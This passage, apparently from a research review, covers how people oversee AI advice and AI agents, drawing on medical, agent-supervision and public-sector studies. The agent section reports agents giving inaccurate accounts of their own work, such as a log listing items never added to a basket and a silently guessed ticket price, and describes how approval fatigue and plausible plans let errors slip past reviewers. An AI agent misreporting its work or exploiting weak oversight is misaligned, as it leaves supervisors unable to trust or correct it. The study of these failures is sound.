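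Which display works better depends on how often the AI is wrong. Per 100 cases, the recommendation led to 6.6 more suitable responses than the full evidence when the AI was right, and 20.6 fewer when it was wrong. If these rates held at other levels of reliability, the two displays would do equally well overall with an AI that was wrong 24% of the time, and the recommendation would do better with one that was wrong less often.

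A missed error may do more harm than a needless override. If it does ten times as much harm, the break-even error rate falls to about 3%. The calculation is only a rough guide, because people would probably respond differently to a model that was usually right, and those who rejected a wrong price range did not always choose the correct one. But it shows why the evidence display does better in an experiment with a very unreliable AI.

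### When the evidence gives the answer away

Le's display was built on a number called the weight of evidence. For each feature of a house and each price range, it equals

**log (P(feature, given this range) ÷ P(feature, given the other ranges))**

A positive weight counts in favour of a price range, and a negative one against it. Suppose old houses are three times as common among low-priced houses as among the rest, and houses with a fireplace are half as common. Using natural logarithms, the weights for "low" are about +1.1 for age and −0.7 for the fireplace, which add up to +0.4. The model totals the weights for each range and, if all the ranges are equally likely to begin with, picks the one with the highest total.

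Anyone who sees all the weights can add them up and arrive at the recommendation, even though the screen never shows it. For one house, all the evidence favoured a medium price and strong evidence counted against a high one. Every participant who saw this display chose medium, but the true price was high, so an informing aid had led them all into a commission error.

The display helped more when the evidence was mixed. In a smaller experiment where people explained their choices, some noticed that the evidence supported two price ranges about equally, and they relied on their own judgement of the house. A recommendation would have hidden how close the model's decision was.

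When participants saw the evidence for the model's answer but not the answer itself, they often couldn't tell which price the evidence supported, so they ignored it and judged the house by themselves. Their answers differed from the model's in 41% of the cases where the model was right. Gajos and Mamykina also hid the answer, but a fact about avocados makes it easy to work out which meal has more fat.

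An evidence display therefore has to be clear enough to use, but the clearer it is, the more it works like a recommendation. This fits the earlier suggestion that the cockpit and space capsule results conflicted because an informing aid helps people catch errors mainly when they still have to do real thinking.

### Similar accuracy, different habits

Two other experiments found no reliable gain in accuracy from evidence alone. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, asked 375 participants in Germany to estimate the probability that each of four people earned more than the median income. Participants had 20 facts about each person, such as age and education. The table uses the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

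| What people saw | Brier score (lower is better) | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence only | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request | 0.230 | 52 |

The groups that received evidence took statistically significantly longer than those that did not, but the differences in accuracy could be due to chance (p = .154).

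They may not have spent that time thinking about the individual, either. When participants described how they had decided, 92% of those without AI mentioned at least one fact about the person, compared with 59% of those who saw only evidence and 66% of those who saw only a recommendation. This measure is indirect, because people with AI may have written about the AI instead, but it gives no indication that evidence kept them more focused on the person than a recommendation did.

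The error rate may help explain why Kornowicz and Le reached different results. Kornowicz's model was wrong about 5 of the 20 individuals in the pool, an error rate of 25%, which is close to the break-even rate calculated from Le's data. The tasks differ too much for this match to mean much, but an evidence display probably helps less when the AI is wrong a quarter of the time than when it is wrong half the time. Kornowicz's model was also only slightly better than the participants, so no display of its output could have helped them much.

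In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) studied how much evidence people require before they accept an answer. They asked 290 people in Britain whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some had no AI, some saw a recommendation with or without further information, and some could explore evidence without a recommendation. The simulated AI was right 70% of the time. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people took 48.5 seconds per decision with evidence alone and 28.9 seconds with a recommendation alone.

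To study the threshold for accepting an answer, Benk and Miller used signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell true from false (*sensitivity*) from how readily they say yes (the *criterion*). If *H* is the share of true themes a person accepts, *F* is the share of false themes they accept, and *Z* converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, then

**sensitivity = Z(H) − Z(F)**

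**criterion = −½ × (Z(H) + Z(F))**

Suppose one investigator accepts 90% of true matches and 30% of false ones, while a colleague accepts 70% and 10%. If half the matches are true, each is right 80% of the time. Both have a sensitivity of 1.81, but the investigator's criterion is −0.38 and the colleague's is +0.38. Someone who compared only their accuracy would not see that the investigator accuses more innocent people and lets fewer guilty people go.

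Compared with no AI, a recommendation alone lowered the criterion by 0.19, a recommendation with tools for exploring alternatives lowered it by 0.21, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. Evidence alone lowered it by 0.09, which was not statistically significant. Benk and Miller conclude that recommendations introduce a hidden bias and that evidence alone does not.

The effects of a bare recommendation and evidence alone differ by only 0.10. That difference could be chance, because its standard error would be about 0.06 if the groups were similar in size. The gap is much clearer between evidence alone and a recommendation with an explanation, which is the "recommend and defend" design that Holmberg and colleagues consider common in AI tools.

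A lower criterion is not necessarily a bias. The baseline estimate was 1.16, so people were very reluctant to say a theme was present, and they remained cautious even after the largest shift. Whether a less cautious standard is worse depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Benk and Miller also report that experts were as susceptible as novices, but these experts were members of the public who knew more about such puzzles, so the result is weak evidence about doctors or forensic analysts.

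### When people do not open the evidence

In Kornowicz's group with evidence on request, only 57 of the 91 participants opened all the evidence in every round, even though accurate estimates could earn them up to £6. Le's participants saw some evidence without asking for it, which may be another reason why their results were better.

People may open even less of the evidence in ordinary use. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, cite earlier research in which a language model listed sources with its answers. Participants opened at least one source only 22–28% of the time, but they still relied less on wrong answers than people who saw no sources. Links may therefore affect trust without leading to much checking.

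Warren and colleagues asked 208 people whether to use an AI system's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. Everyone saw the verdict and the system's stated certainty, and could open the two documents the verdict was based on. Participants rated these documents the most useful source of information, whether the AI was right or wrong, but used them less often when the system also provided a written explanation. The experiment compared kinds of explanation, and no group saw the evidence without a verdict.

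In an early version of the task, Warren and colleagues asked people whether the claim was true. In three trial sessions, participants often read the documents and paid little attention to the AI. The researchers then changed the question to whether to use the AI's verdict, partly to make people look at it. Three people are too few to show much, but a hospital could face the same choice of question. Asking a doctor "What is wrong with this patient?" may lead to more reading of the chart than asking "Do you accept this diagnosis?"

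*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) attributes part of people's over-reliance on AI to badly designed payment incentives, and reports that better incentives reduced over-reliance and improved the joint performance of people and AI. This fits the earlier calculation of when a check is worthwhile.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Designers can also keep the recommendation but ask people to decide first. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested this and two other ways of slowing people down, a forced wait and a recommendation shown only on request. According to Gajos and Mamykina, these measures reduced over-reliance on the AI but did not eliminate it.

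Gajos and Mamykina's experiment suggests that deciding before seeing an AI's advice does not make people think harder about it. Participants who decided first gave initial answers no better than those of people without AI, and their final answers improved because many switched to the recommendation. They learned nothing measurable from the explanation. Deciding first may make people more willing to trust their own judgement without making them examine the AI's reasons more closely.

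Having people decide before they see an AI's advice would also make them reject good advice. Le and colleagues summarise experiments in which radiologists who judged X-rays before seeing an AI's opinion were less likely to use it, even though the AI was more accurate. Holmberg and colleagues make the related objection that the person and the AI still analyse the case separately, so the person has to interpret the AI's answer afterwards, while anchored to their own. Deciding first therefore seems to prevent some commission errors but cause some false overrides.

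Another option is for the AI to recommend selectively. Kornowicz describes an experiment by Ma and colleagues in which the AI gave a recommendation only when it was more likely to be right about the case, and otherwise gave only an explanation. Participants thought more independently and relied less on wrong advice. This approach needs an AI that can identify which cases are difficult for it.

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's advice is useful because it records what they would have done alone. Without that record, nobody can tell whether a doctor who agrees with the AI's wrong diagnosis was misled by it or would have made the same mistake anyway.

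### Wrong advice in medical experiments

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, studied automation bias in pathology, the examination of tissue for disease. They asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with an AI's estimates. In each session, they judged half the images under time pressure.

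The AI improved the estimates overall, but experts who had been right by themselves changed to a wrong answer after inaccurate advice at a rate of about 7%. Earlier research in other medical fields found rates of 6–11%. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. No group repeated the task without AI, so some reversals may have occurred because people do not always judge the same image the same way twice.

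Researchers often measure how far advice moves an estimate with the *weight of advice*:

**(final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)**

An expert who first estimates 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Using a related statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's first estimate. Time pressure increased the AI's influence, and experts with more professional experience relied on it less.

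Rosbach and colleagues call this anchoring, but a weight of about a half is generally reasonable for independent, well-intentioned advice, so the average does not show that the experts were complacent. The reversals are better evidence of harm. The experiment tested only numerical advice, so it cannot show whether highlighting the tumour cells without counting them would have caused fewer errors.

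An earlier mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues found a much larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were right, which established trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

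These gaps include both the benefit of correct suggestions and the harm of incorrect ones, so they overstate how much incorrect suggestions hurt compared with working alone. Other evidence suggests that wrong advice can be worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic task in which incorrect AI recommendations reduced the accuracy of 223 health professionals below their baseline. It also reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. The mammography and pathology experiments each tested a single form of advice.

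Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared forms of AI advice in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 patient cases with scans. One group had no AI, and the others saw output from GPT-4, now an old model, in one of three formats. The last column covers cases where both the AI's diagnosis and its explanation were wrong.

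| Format | AI's own accuracy | Change in radiologists' accuracy, in percentage points | Gave the AI's wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | +5.0 (not significant) | 30.6% |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses | 65% for the top one | +2.5 (not significant) | 80.0% |
| Diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 | 30.4% |

When the top answer was wrong, radiologists who saw an ordered list of diagnoses gave that answer far more often than those who saw only one diagnosis. One might have expected the list to remind doctors of alternatives, since it is closer to informing than a single recommendation is. But an ordered list may make its top answer look as if someone has already compared it with the others.

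However, the number of cases the AI got wrong varied by format, and the cases where the list was wrong may have been harder. The AI was also most accurate when it set out its reasoning, which could explain part of that format's advantage. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where all the formats were right or all were wrong, step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant effect. The experiment is good evidence that format matters, but weaker evidence that reading the AI's reasoning helps doctors catch its errors.

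Another experiment casts some doubt on that idea. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that lists of possible diagnoses from language models helped less experienced doctors but not specialists. Biased output greatly reduced the benefit, and adding step-by-step reasoning did not restore it.

Some randomised trials vary whether the advice is correct but not the form it takes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* compares AI-trained doctors who receive faulty advice with those who receive error-free advice; both groups are free to ignore it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 AI-trained doctors, tests whether a nudge can make them more careful. These trials can measure the harm from wrong advice or the value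 of a nudge, but not whether doctors would do better with no recommendation.

None of these medical experiments included a group that saw the AI's evidence without a diagnosis or an estimate. The case for showing evidence alone therefore depends on experiments in which laypeople judged meals, house prices, incomes and word puzzles. A doctor may know enough to notice misleading evidence that a layperson would accept, but may also have less time to read the evidence.

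## Experiments with AI agents that carry out tasks

In the experiments with AI advice, nothing happened until a person made the final choice. An AI agent is a language model that plans a task and carries it out using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. It is therefore an acting system, even if it stops for approval along the way. Controlled studies of people supervising agents are recent and mostly small. Most compare ways of supervising an agent. Testing the claim about engagement requires comparing an agent with a tool that only advises, and very few studies do this.

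### What one approval covers

The acting aid in the space capsule asked for approval of one repair for one fault. An agent may take dozens of steps and ask only once. Suppose a hospital uses an agent to arrange a patient's discharge. It reads the notes, books a scan, orders the medicines and writes to the family doctor. If this takes 20 steps, and each independently has a 1% chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one error is

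**1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%**

The earlier formula shows why checking every step may not be worthwhile. If an error wastes 100 minutes and a check catches 80% of errors, checking one step saves 0.8 minutes on average, so a nurse who needs a minute per check loses time by checking every step. A 5-minute review of the whole job saves about 9 minutes on average, even if it catches only half the errors. These numbers are invented, and the result is different for steps that nobody can undo, such as sending the wrong letter, because a review at the end may come too late to prevent the harm.

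Reviewing a whole job is also different from checking one dose. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that an approver has to judge each decision as an expert would, foresee side effects, and remember both the plan and what the agent has already done. It also argues that current interfaces are not designed to help approvers remember all this.

Agents also write their own plans and progress reports, and this fluent prose can look reasonable even when the work is wrong. Some errors are visible only in the result or on a web page that the agent opened but the reviewer did not. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) includes a small preliminary study in which participants often looked further only if the output did not visibly work. A program that runs smoothly but calculates the wrong dose would pass that check.

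### Approving the plan or approving each step

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) varied how much people took part in an agent's work. The researchers gave 248 online participants six everyday tasks, which the agent carried out with simulated tools. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, now an old model. It first wrote a step-by-step plan and then turned each main step into one action.

One group could edit the plan before the agent started. Another could approve, correct or replace each action. A third could do both, and a fourth could do neither. The table shows how often the task ended correctly.

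| Task | Neither | Steps only | Plan only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Credit card payment (flawed plan) | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Television repair booking (flawed plan) | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Alarm setting (good plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Flight booking (good plan) | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan (good plan) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
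| Average | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The averages do not differ significantly, but the effects on some individual tasks were large. The plan for the currency exchanges put two transactions into one step, so the agent carried out only one of them. People who could edit the plan could fix this by splitting the step, though only about one in ten ended up with a correct result. People who could only approve or reject actions never succeeded, because the interface gave them no way to add the missing step once the agent had started.

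For the trip to Japan, the plan was fine, but the agent usually picked an itinerary that did not match the request. Having users approve each step raised the success rate from 6% to 23%, while having them edit the plan did not improve it. Over three-quarters of the people who could have corrected the itinerary still got a wrong result.

The alarm task also succeeded significantly less often when people could edit the plan, which was already correct. These edits resemble false overrides.

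Of the 121 participants who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, and of the 124 who could intervene during execution, 114 did so. The second group replaced the agent's action with one of their own 445 times. These interventions did not reliably improve average success, which is another reason not to judge oversight by the number of interventions.

He and colleagues conclude that plausible plans mislead people. In the groups that could not edit plans, 79% to 97% of people said they trusted each flawed plan to produce a correct outcome. But the scoring understated the quality of their judgement in one case and overstated it in another. The credit card plan counted as flawed, yet the agent completed that task correctly 78% of the time without help, so trusting it was reasonable. The plan for Japan counted as good, and people who trusted it got credit for sound judgement, although it led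 to a correct trip only 6% of the time when nobody intervened.

A good plan is therefore weak evidence of a good result. In the experiment, 235 of the 717 tasks with a top-rated plan still ended with a wrong result, mostly because the agent entered a wrong detail or failed to produce a usable action. Someone approving a plan can't see these errors because they occur later, when the agent carries it out.

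Seeing the agent act did not make people much better at judging its work either. For the trip to Japan, 63% of those who only watched misjudged whether the result was correct, compared with 62% of those who approved each step under the same automatic plan. People were less confident about a stage when they had taken part in it. Their lower confidence may be a good thing, because the group that took no part was the most confident, and about half of its tasks failed.

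All four groups in this experiment supervised an agent, and no group received advice and carried out the actions themselves. The results are therefore about how to design approval, and they don't show whether people oversee advice better than they oversee an agent.

### Checking a finished job

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a computer-use agent, which operates a web browser on a person's behalf. Each study had 12 participants. Those in the first two were employees of a large technology firm who had some experience with agents.

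In the opening study, participants ran three tasks at once. They could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser, approve actions that were hard to reverse, and read a summary at the end. Even with these checkpoints, 16 of the 31 attempts that did not run out of time or hit technical errors ended with a wrong result.

| Task | Wrong results |
|---|---|
| Add a pizza to an online order | 1 of 9 |
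| List a website's tuna appetizers | 5 of 10 |
| Compare the cost of aquarium passes and day tickets | 10 of 12 |

In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. A catch rate does not measure how often people correct the errors they notice.

In the one wrong pizza order, the agent's log listed three items as added to the basket, while the browser showed two. The participant believed the log. When a supervisor relies on the agent's own account, the same fault can corrupt both the work and the evidence about it, a risk that an infusion pump's display does not usually pose.

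Some participants noticed a warning sign but carried on. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and said this rather defeated the point, but decided to trust it anyway. Handling three tasks at once may have contributed, as the attentional model of complacency would predict, but the study had no single-task group for comparison.

In the next study, participants only reviewed finished answers from an agent running on GPT-4o and judged whether each was correct. The researchers built three summaries of the agent's work. A *flowchart* showed the sequence of actions, a *citation* display linked statements in the answer to screenshots, and a *specification* display listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. The full log was also always available.

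| Display | Judged wrong answers correctly | Judged right answers correctly | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 427 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 294 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 542 seconds |

(For some tasks, the researchers also accepted "insufficient information" as a correct judgement.)

People did worst with the flowchart, which focused most on the process. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent had approached the task sensibly. The list of assumptions drew attention to things a sensible process can hide, such as a price the agent had guessed. The difference between the two formats resembles the difference between reading an argument for an answer and checking the answer against what one asked for.

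The ranking is tentative. Each figure for wrong answers comes from only 23 judgements, and each display had its own tasks, so the specification display may have had easier ones. The rates may also be higher than in ordinary work, because people knew that checking was their whole job and two-thirds of the answers were wrong.

The last study tested a new interface based on these findings. Participants found errors about 0.65 standard deviations faster but were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right. With 12 participants, the study may have been too small to detect a modest gain in accuracy. Still, a hospital that judged such an interface by how quickly staff finished their reviews, or how confident they felt afterwards, could wrongly conclude that oversight had improved.

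### Choosing where to put the checkpoint

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, distinguishes four kinds of oversight: setting limits beforehand, planning together with the agent, monitoring it as it runs, and reviewing the output. The experiments suggest that planning, monitoring and reviewing catch different errors. A missing transaction was easiest to repair in the plan, while the wrong itinerary appeared only when the agent acted. A guessed ticket price could be visible in the log during the run, but a reviewer could also find it afterwards by checking where each number came from.

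Approving every step gives people the most chances to intervene, but they may stop using those chances. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity see a core weakness in approval fatigue, in which people get used to prompts and approve without looking. Each person in He's experiment dealt with only six tasks, too few to show what happens after hundreds of prompts. Of the software practitioners surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 30.8% review an agent's changes step by step, and several of those interviewed do not always read the reasoning the agent displays.

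A review at the end avoids most of these interruptions, but it requires that the work can be undone. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends having agents favour reversible actions, such as writing a draft instead of sending a message or moving a file to a recycle bin instead of deleting it. The discharge agent could then prepare the letter, the booking and the prescription, and a doctor could review all three before anything left the hospital. The agent would then be a recommending aid for the most important steps and still carry out the rest by itself.

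This arrangement is a reasonable inference from the separate findings. None of these experiments randomly assigned people to approve a plan, approve each step or review finished work on the same tasks, so it is unknown how the three methods compare at catching problems.

### An assistant compared with an agent

Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Code with Me or for Me?*, compared a tool that gives advice with one that takes action. Twenty students who regularly used the coding assistant GitHub Copilot worked on one programming task with Copilot and another of the same type with OpenHands, a coding agent. Copilot suggested code and answered questions, and the students ran the code themselves. OpenHands could edit files, run programs and fix errors on its own. Three of the four researchers were affiliated with All Hands AI, the company that develops OpenHands.

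Participants completed 60% of tasks correctly with the agent and 25% with the assistant. Correct solutions took an average of 12.5 minutes of the participant's time with the agent and 25.1 minutes with the assistant.

The time figures are a poor measure of checking. The Copilot figure covers the whole session, whereas the OpenHands figure covers only the periods between the agent stopping and restarting after the person's next message. It leaves out time spent watching the agent work and includes time spent writing instructions. The averages also exclude wrong and unfinished solutions, so they describe different sets of people.

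In the recordings, participants using Copilot always ran the code themselves to see whether it worked. With OpenHands, they tended to ask the agent to run the code and explain what it had changed. They were still checking, but much of their evidence came from the agent itself, as with the pizza order. A majority (55%) also reported understanding Copilot's output better, though the overall preference was not statistically significant (p = .07). One participant said that Copilot's bad code and errors helped them understand the changes.

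This gives modest support to the idea that people engage less closely with a system that acts. It does not show that they catch fewer errors, because the researchers planted none and did not report how many wrong solutions people recognised as wrong. The two products also differed in more than their ability to act, since participants could choose among several language models in Copilot, while OpenHands always used Claude Sonnet 3.7. None of the participants had used a coding agent before.

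A student project by Qasemzadeh (2026), *The Impact of AI Execution Autonomy on User Task Performance*, comes closer to comparing levels of automation within one system. It randomly assigned people to one of three versions of a website for registering for exams. In the manual version, people made all the choices. In the assistance version, the system suggested a set of exams, which people could modify. In the execution version, the system decided the registration itself, and people could accept it, reject it or ask for another. 160 of the people assigned started the task.

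People finished faster, made fewer errors and gave up less often with the two supported versions than with the manual one. The share of people who intervened at all did not differ significantly among the three versions. People intervened fewer times in both supported versions, but this is hard to interpret because editing a field counted as an intervention, and that is how people did the task in the manual version.

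The project was a master's assignment, and the website was not tied to any particular AI model. It compared the right versions but did not measure whether people caught a wrong registration, which is the outcome that matters most for oversight. The space capsule experiment did measure whether people caught errors, using matched aids, but no agent study described here repeats that test with a multi-step task.

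Such a test would need two versions of the same model, one that proposes each action and one that performs it, and a set of actions that the researchers had already classified as right or wrong. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) has such a set. It presents each participant with 18 agent actions, 11 that the task requires and seven that go beyond what the agent should do. Researchers can use a set like this to calculate a catch rate and a false-override rate.

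### What people learn when they delegate

Supervising an agent also requires enough skill to recognise its mistakes, and Bainbridge worried that people lose that skill, or never acquire it, when a machine does the work. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested the second possibility. They asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library that none of them had used before. Half could use a GPT-4o chat assistant that had access to their code and could write a full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

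The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a difference of about 0.74 standard deviations (p = .01), and was not significantly faster at the tasks. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a supervisor of a coding agent most needs. Programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to resolve them alone, which probably taught them how to do so.

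Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the people who had AI and sorted them by how they used it.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or verify their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
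| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

People who delegated the coding finished soonest and scored 39%. Two others also let the assistant write their code but then asked it questions about the result. They took less than five minutes longer and scored 86%. This suggests that people can still learn when they hand over the work, if they go back and make sure they understand it. Similarly, Gajos and Mamykina found that people learned more from an explanation when they had to work out the answer themselves.

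However, only access to the assistant was randomly assigned, and participants chose these habits themselves. Those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or more capable to begin with, and might have scored well anyway. With two to seven people in each row, one unusual person could also change an average considerably.

That comparison also can't show whether an AI that acts affects people differently from one that advises, because the assistant worked through chat and people had to put its code into their programs themselves. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with agents, because people no longer have to think through what to ask. That is plausible, but testing it would require a third group that used an agent. The quiz also came right after the tasks, so it measured what people had learned in about half an hour with an unfamiliar tool, not whether experienced programmers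 lose skills they already have.

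## Records of advisory systems in hospitals and public offices

Most experiments on automation last hours or days, whereas a doctor or a job-centre clerk may use the same software for years, with a full caseload and a supervisor who can question any decision. Workplace records can show how people oversee software under those conditions. But nobody plants errors in a working system as experimenters do, so it is usually unclear which outputs were wrong. Organisations can, however, easily measure the override rate, which is the share of outputs that staff reject.

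### Reading an override rate

Suppose a hospital's prescribing software issues 1,000 warnings a month on each of two wards, and 100 of each ward's warnings concern a real danger. Doctors on the first ward read the warnings. They dismiss 880 of the 900 needless ones and 20 of the 100 that matter. Doctors on the second ward have alarm fatigue, meaning they have seen so many needless warnings that they dismiss most of them unread. They dismiss 810 of the needless warnings and 90 of those that matter.

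The software also recommends 1,000 doses a month on each ward, and 10 of them are wrong. Doctors on the first ward reject eight of the wrong doses and 12 correct ones. Doctors on the second ward never compare a dose with the chart, but they reject 20 correct doses because they prefer round numbers.

| | Warnings dismissed | Important warnings heeded | Doses rejected | Wrong doses caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
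| First ward | 90% | 80 of 100 | 2% | 8 of 10 |
| Second ward | 90% | 10 of 100 | 2% | 0 of 10 |

Doctors in the two wards override the software at the same rate, but only those in the first ward are overseeing it well. They dismiss nearly all its warnings because most are unnecessary, and accept nearly all the doses it suggests because most are right.

The override rate, *R*, depends on three other numbers:

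**R = e × C + (1 − e) × F**

where *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *C* is the catch rate and *F* is the false-override rate. Anyone who can estimate *e* can work out some limits. The catch rate cannot be higher than R ÷ e, so if 10% of the doses were wrong, a ward that rejected 2% of them would have caught at most a fifth of the errors. Similarly, if only 60% of the warnings were needless, a ward that dismissed 90% of them must have dismissed at least three-quarters of the important ones. An override rate can therefore reveal poor oversight, given an estimate of the error rate, but it cannot establish that oversight is good.

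To find the catch rate, the hospital also has to review some of the outputs that doctors accepted. Suppose doctors on a ward accept 980 doses and reject 20. A pharmacist finds that 15 of the rejected doses were wrong, as were 6 of 100 accepted doses chosen at random. That suggests about 59 of the 980 accepted doses were wrong, so the doctors caught roughly 15 of 74 wrong doses, or 20%.

The hospital figures are invented. The real records that follow come from job centres and child-welfare offices.

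### Polish clerks and the computer's category

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* describes profile I as people likely to find work fairly quickly and profile II as people who needed more help but seemed promising. Profile III was for people with serious difficulties, such as addiction or chronic illness. Most of the resources went to profile II, and job centres had little to offer people in profile III.

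The software used 24 items of information. Eight, such as age and education, were already on file, and a clerk entered the other 16 during an interview by choosing from fixed lists of answers. The software turned the answers into points, compared the result with fixed cut-offs and recommended a profile. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025) explain in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* that the clerk made the final choice but had to justify it only when it differed from the recommendation. The software was a recommending aid, but it came close to an acting system that needs approval, because a clerk who agreed had little left to do.

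Clerks rarely overrode the system's recommendations. AlgorithmWatch cites early statistics that put the rate at just under 1%, while Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur cite earlier research on the same system that put it below 4%. The two figures may cover different periods.

Staff rarely overrode the recommendations, even though they did not think the recommendations were good. In an official evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. AlgorithmWatch reports that clerks mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail and also feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned an override. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) also found that staff were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to overrule it, and traces this reluctance partly to policy and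 the way offices were run.

The rate also misses some interventions. Some clerks chose answers in the interview form to get the profile they wanted, so they overruled the software but were recorded as agreeing with it. The true rate of intervention was therefore higher than 1% or 4%, although nobody knows by how much. These interventions may not all have been corrections, since a clerk could also choose answers just to please the person being interviewed.

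It is also hard to say how many of the recommendations were wrong. The ministry had set the formula to put about 60% of people in profile II and 20% in each of the others, and Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur report that no statistical analysis linked the profiles to people's needs. In 2015, the ministry adjusted the formula to put 70% in profile II and 15% in each of the others. It estimated that this would affect the profiles of more than 10% of the unemployed, though nothing about those people had changed.

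If each person had one suitable profile, the old and new formulas could not both have been right about the people they classified differently, so that estimate implies that at least one formula was wrong about roughly 5% or more of the unemployed. If clerks openly overrode 1% of that formula's recommendations, they corrected at most a fifth of its errors, and if they overrode 4%, at most four-fifths. This is only an illustration, because the law left the boundaries between profiles vague, but it suggests that an override rate near 1% was too low for a system like this one.

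### A faulty risk score in Allegheny County

Records from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, are unusual because researchers could tell which of the tool's outputs were wrong. Staff on the county's child-welfare hotline take calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide whether to send someone to investigate. Since August 2016, a statistical tool has given them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on public records about the family. The score estimates how likely a child is to be placed outside the home or be the subject of another call.

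For most calls, the tool only gives staff information. But if the placement score for any child is 18 or more, the screen labels the call a "mandatory screen-in", meaning the county should investigate. Staff need a supervisor's approval to close such a call without an investigation.

For a time, a technical fault gave the tool wrong data, often recording zeros where a family did have a history. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores that staff should have seen. They studied 11,802 calls from January 2015 to December 2017, excluding those the county was legally required to investigate.

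| Calls after the tool arrived | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| All calls labelled mandatory | 66% |
| Calls labelled mandatory by mistake | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, true score higher | almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, true score the same or lower | about 30% |

Staff rejected 43% of the mistaken labels and 34% of all labels, so they must have rejected fewer than 34% of the correct ones. They were therefore better than chance at telling the two apart, even though every rejection needed a supervisor's approval. More than half of the mistaken labels still led to an investigation. Some of those investigations may have been justified, because a caller can report something alarming about a family whose records look harmless.

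The tool also made errors in the other direction, displaying middling scores for some families that should have had higher ones. Staff were about twice as likely to investigate these families as others with similar displayed scores. Among the calls they investigated, more than half of the underrated families went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others. Staff had apparently found real problems that the displayed score did not reflect.

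Staff may have done so without checking the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff might have detected the fault if the screen had shown the data behind each score, which implies that they did not detect it. Staff heard the call, could read the family's records, and probably formed their own view of the risk. This protected families from some of the tool's errors, but it did not lead anyone to report the fault, and reporting faults is also part of oversight. Similarly, if doctors on one ward correct a faulty program's doses without reporting the fault, their patients are safer than if the doctors had followed the program, but it will keep recommending wrong doses to everyone else.

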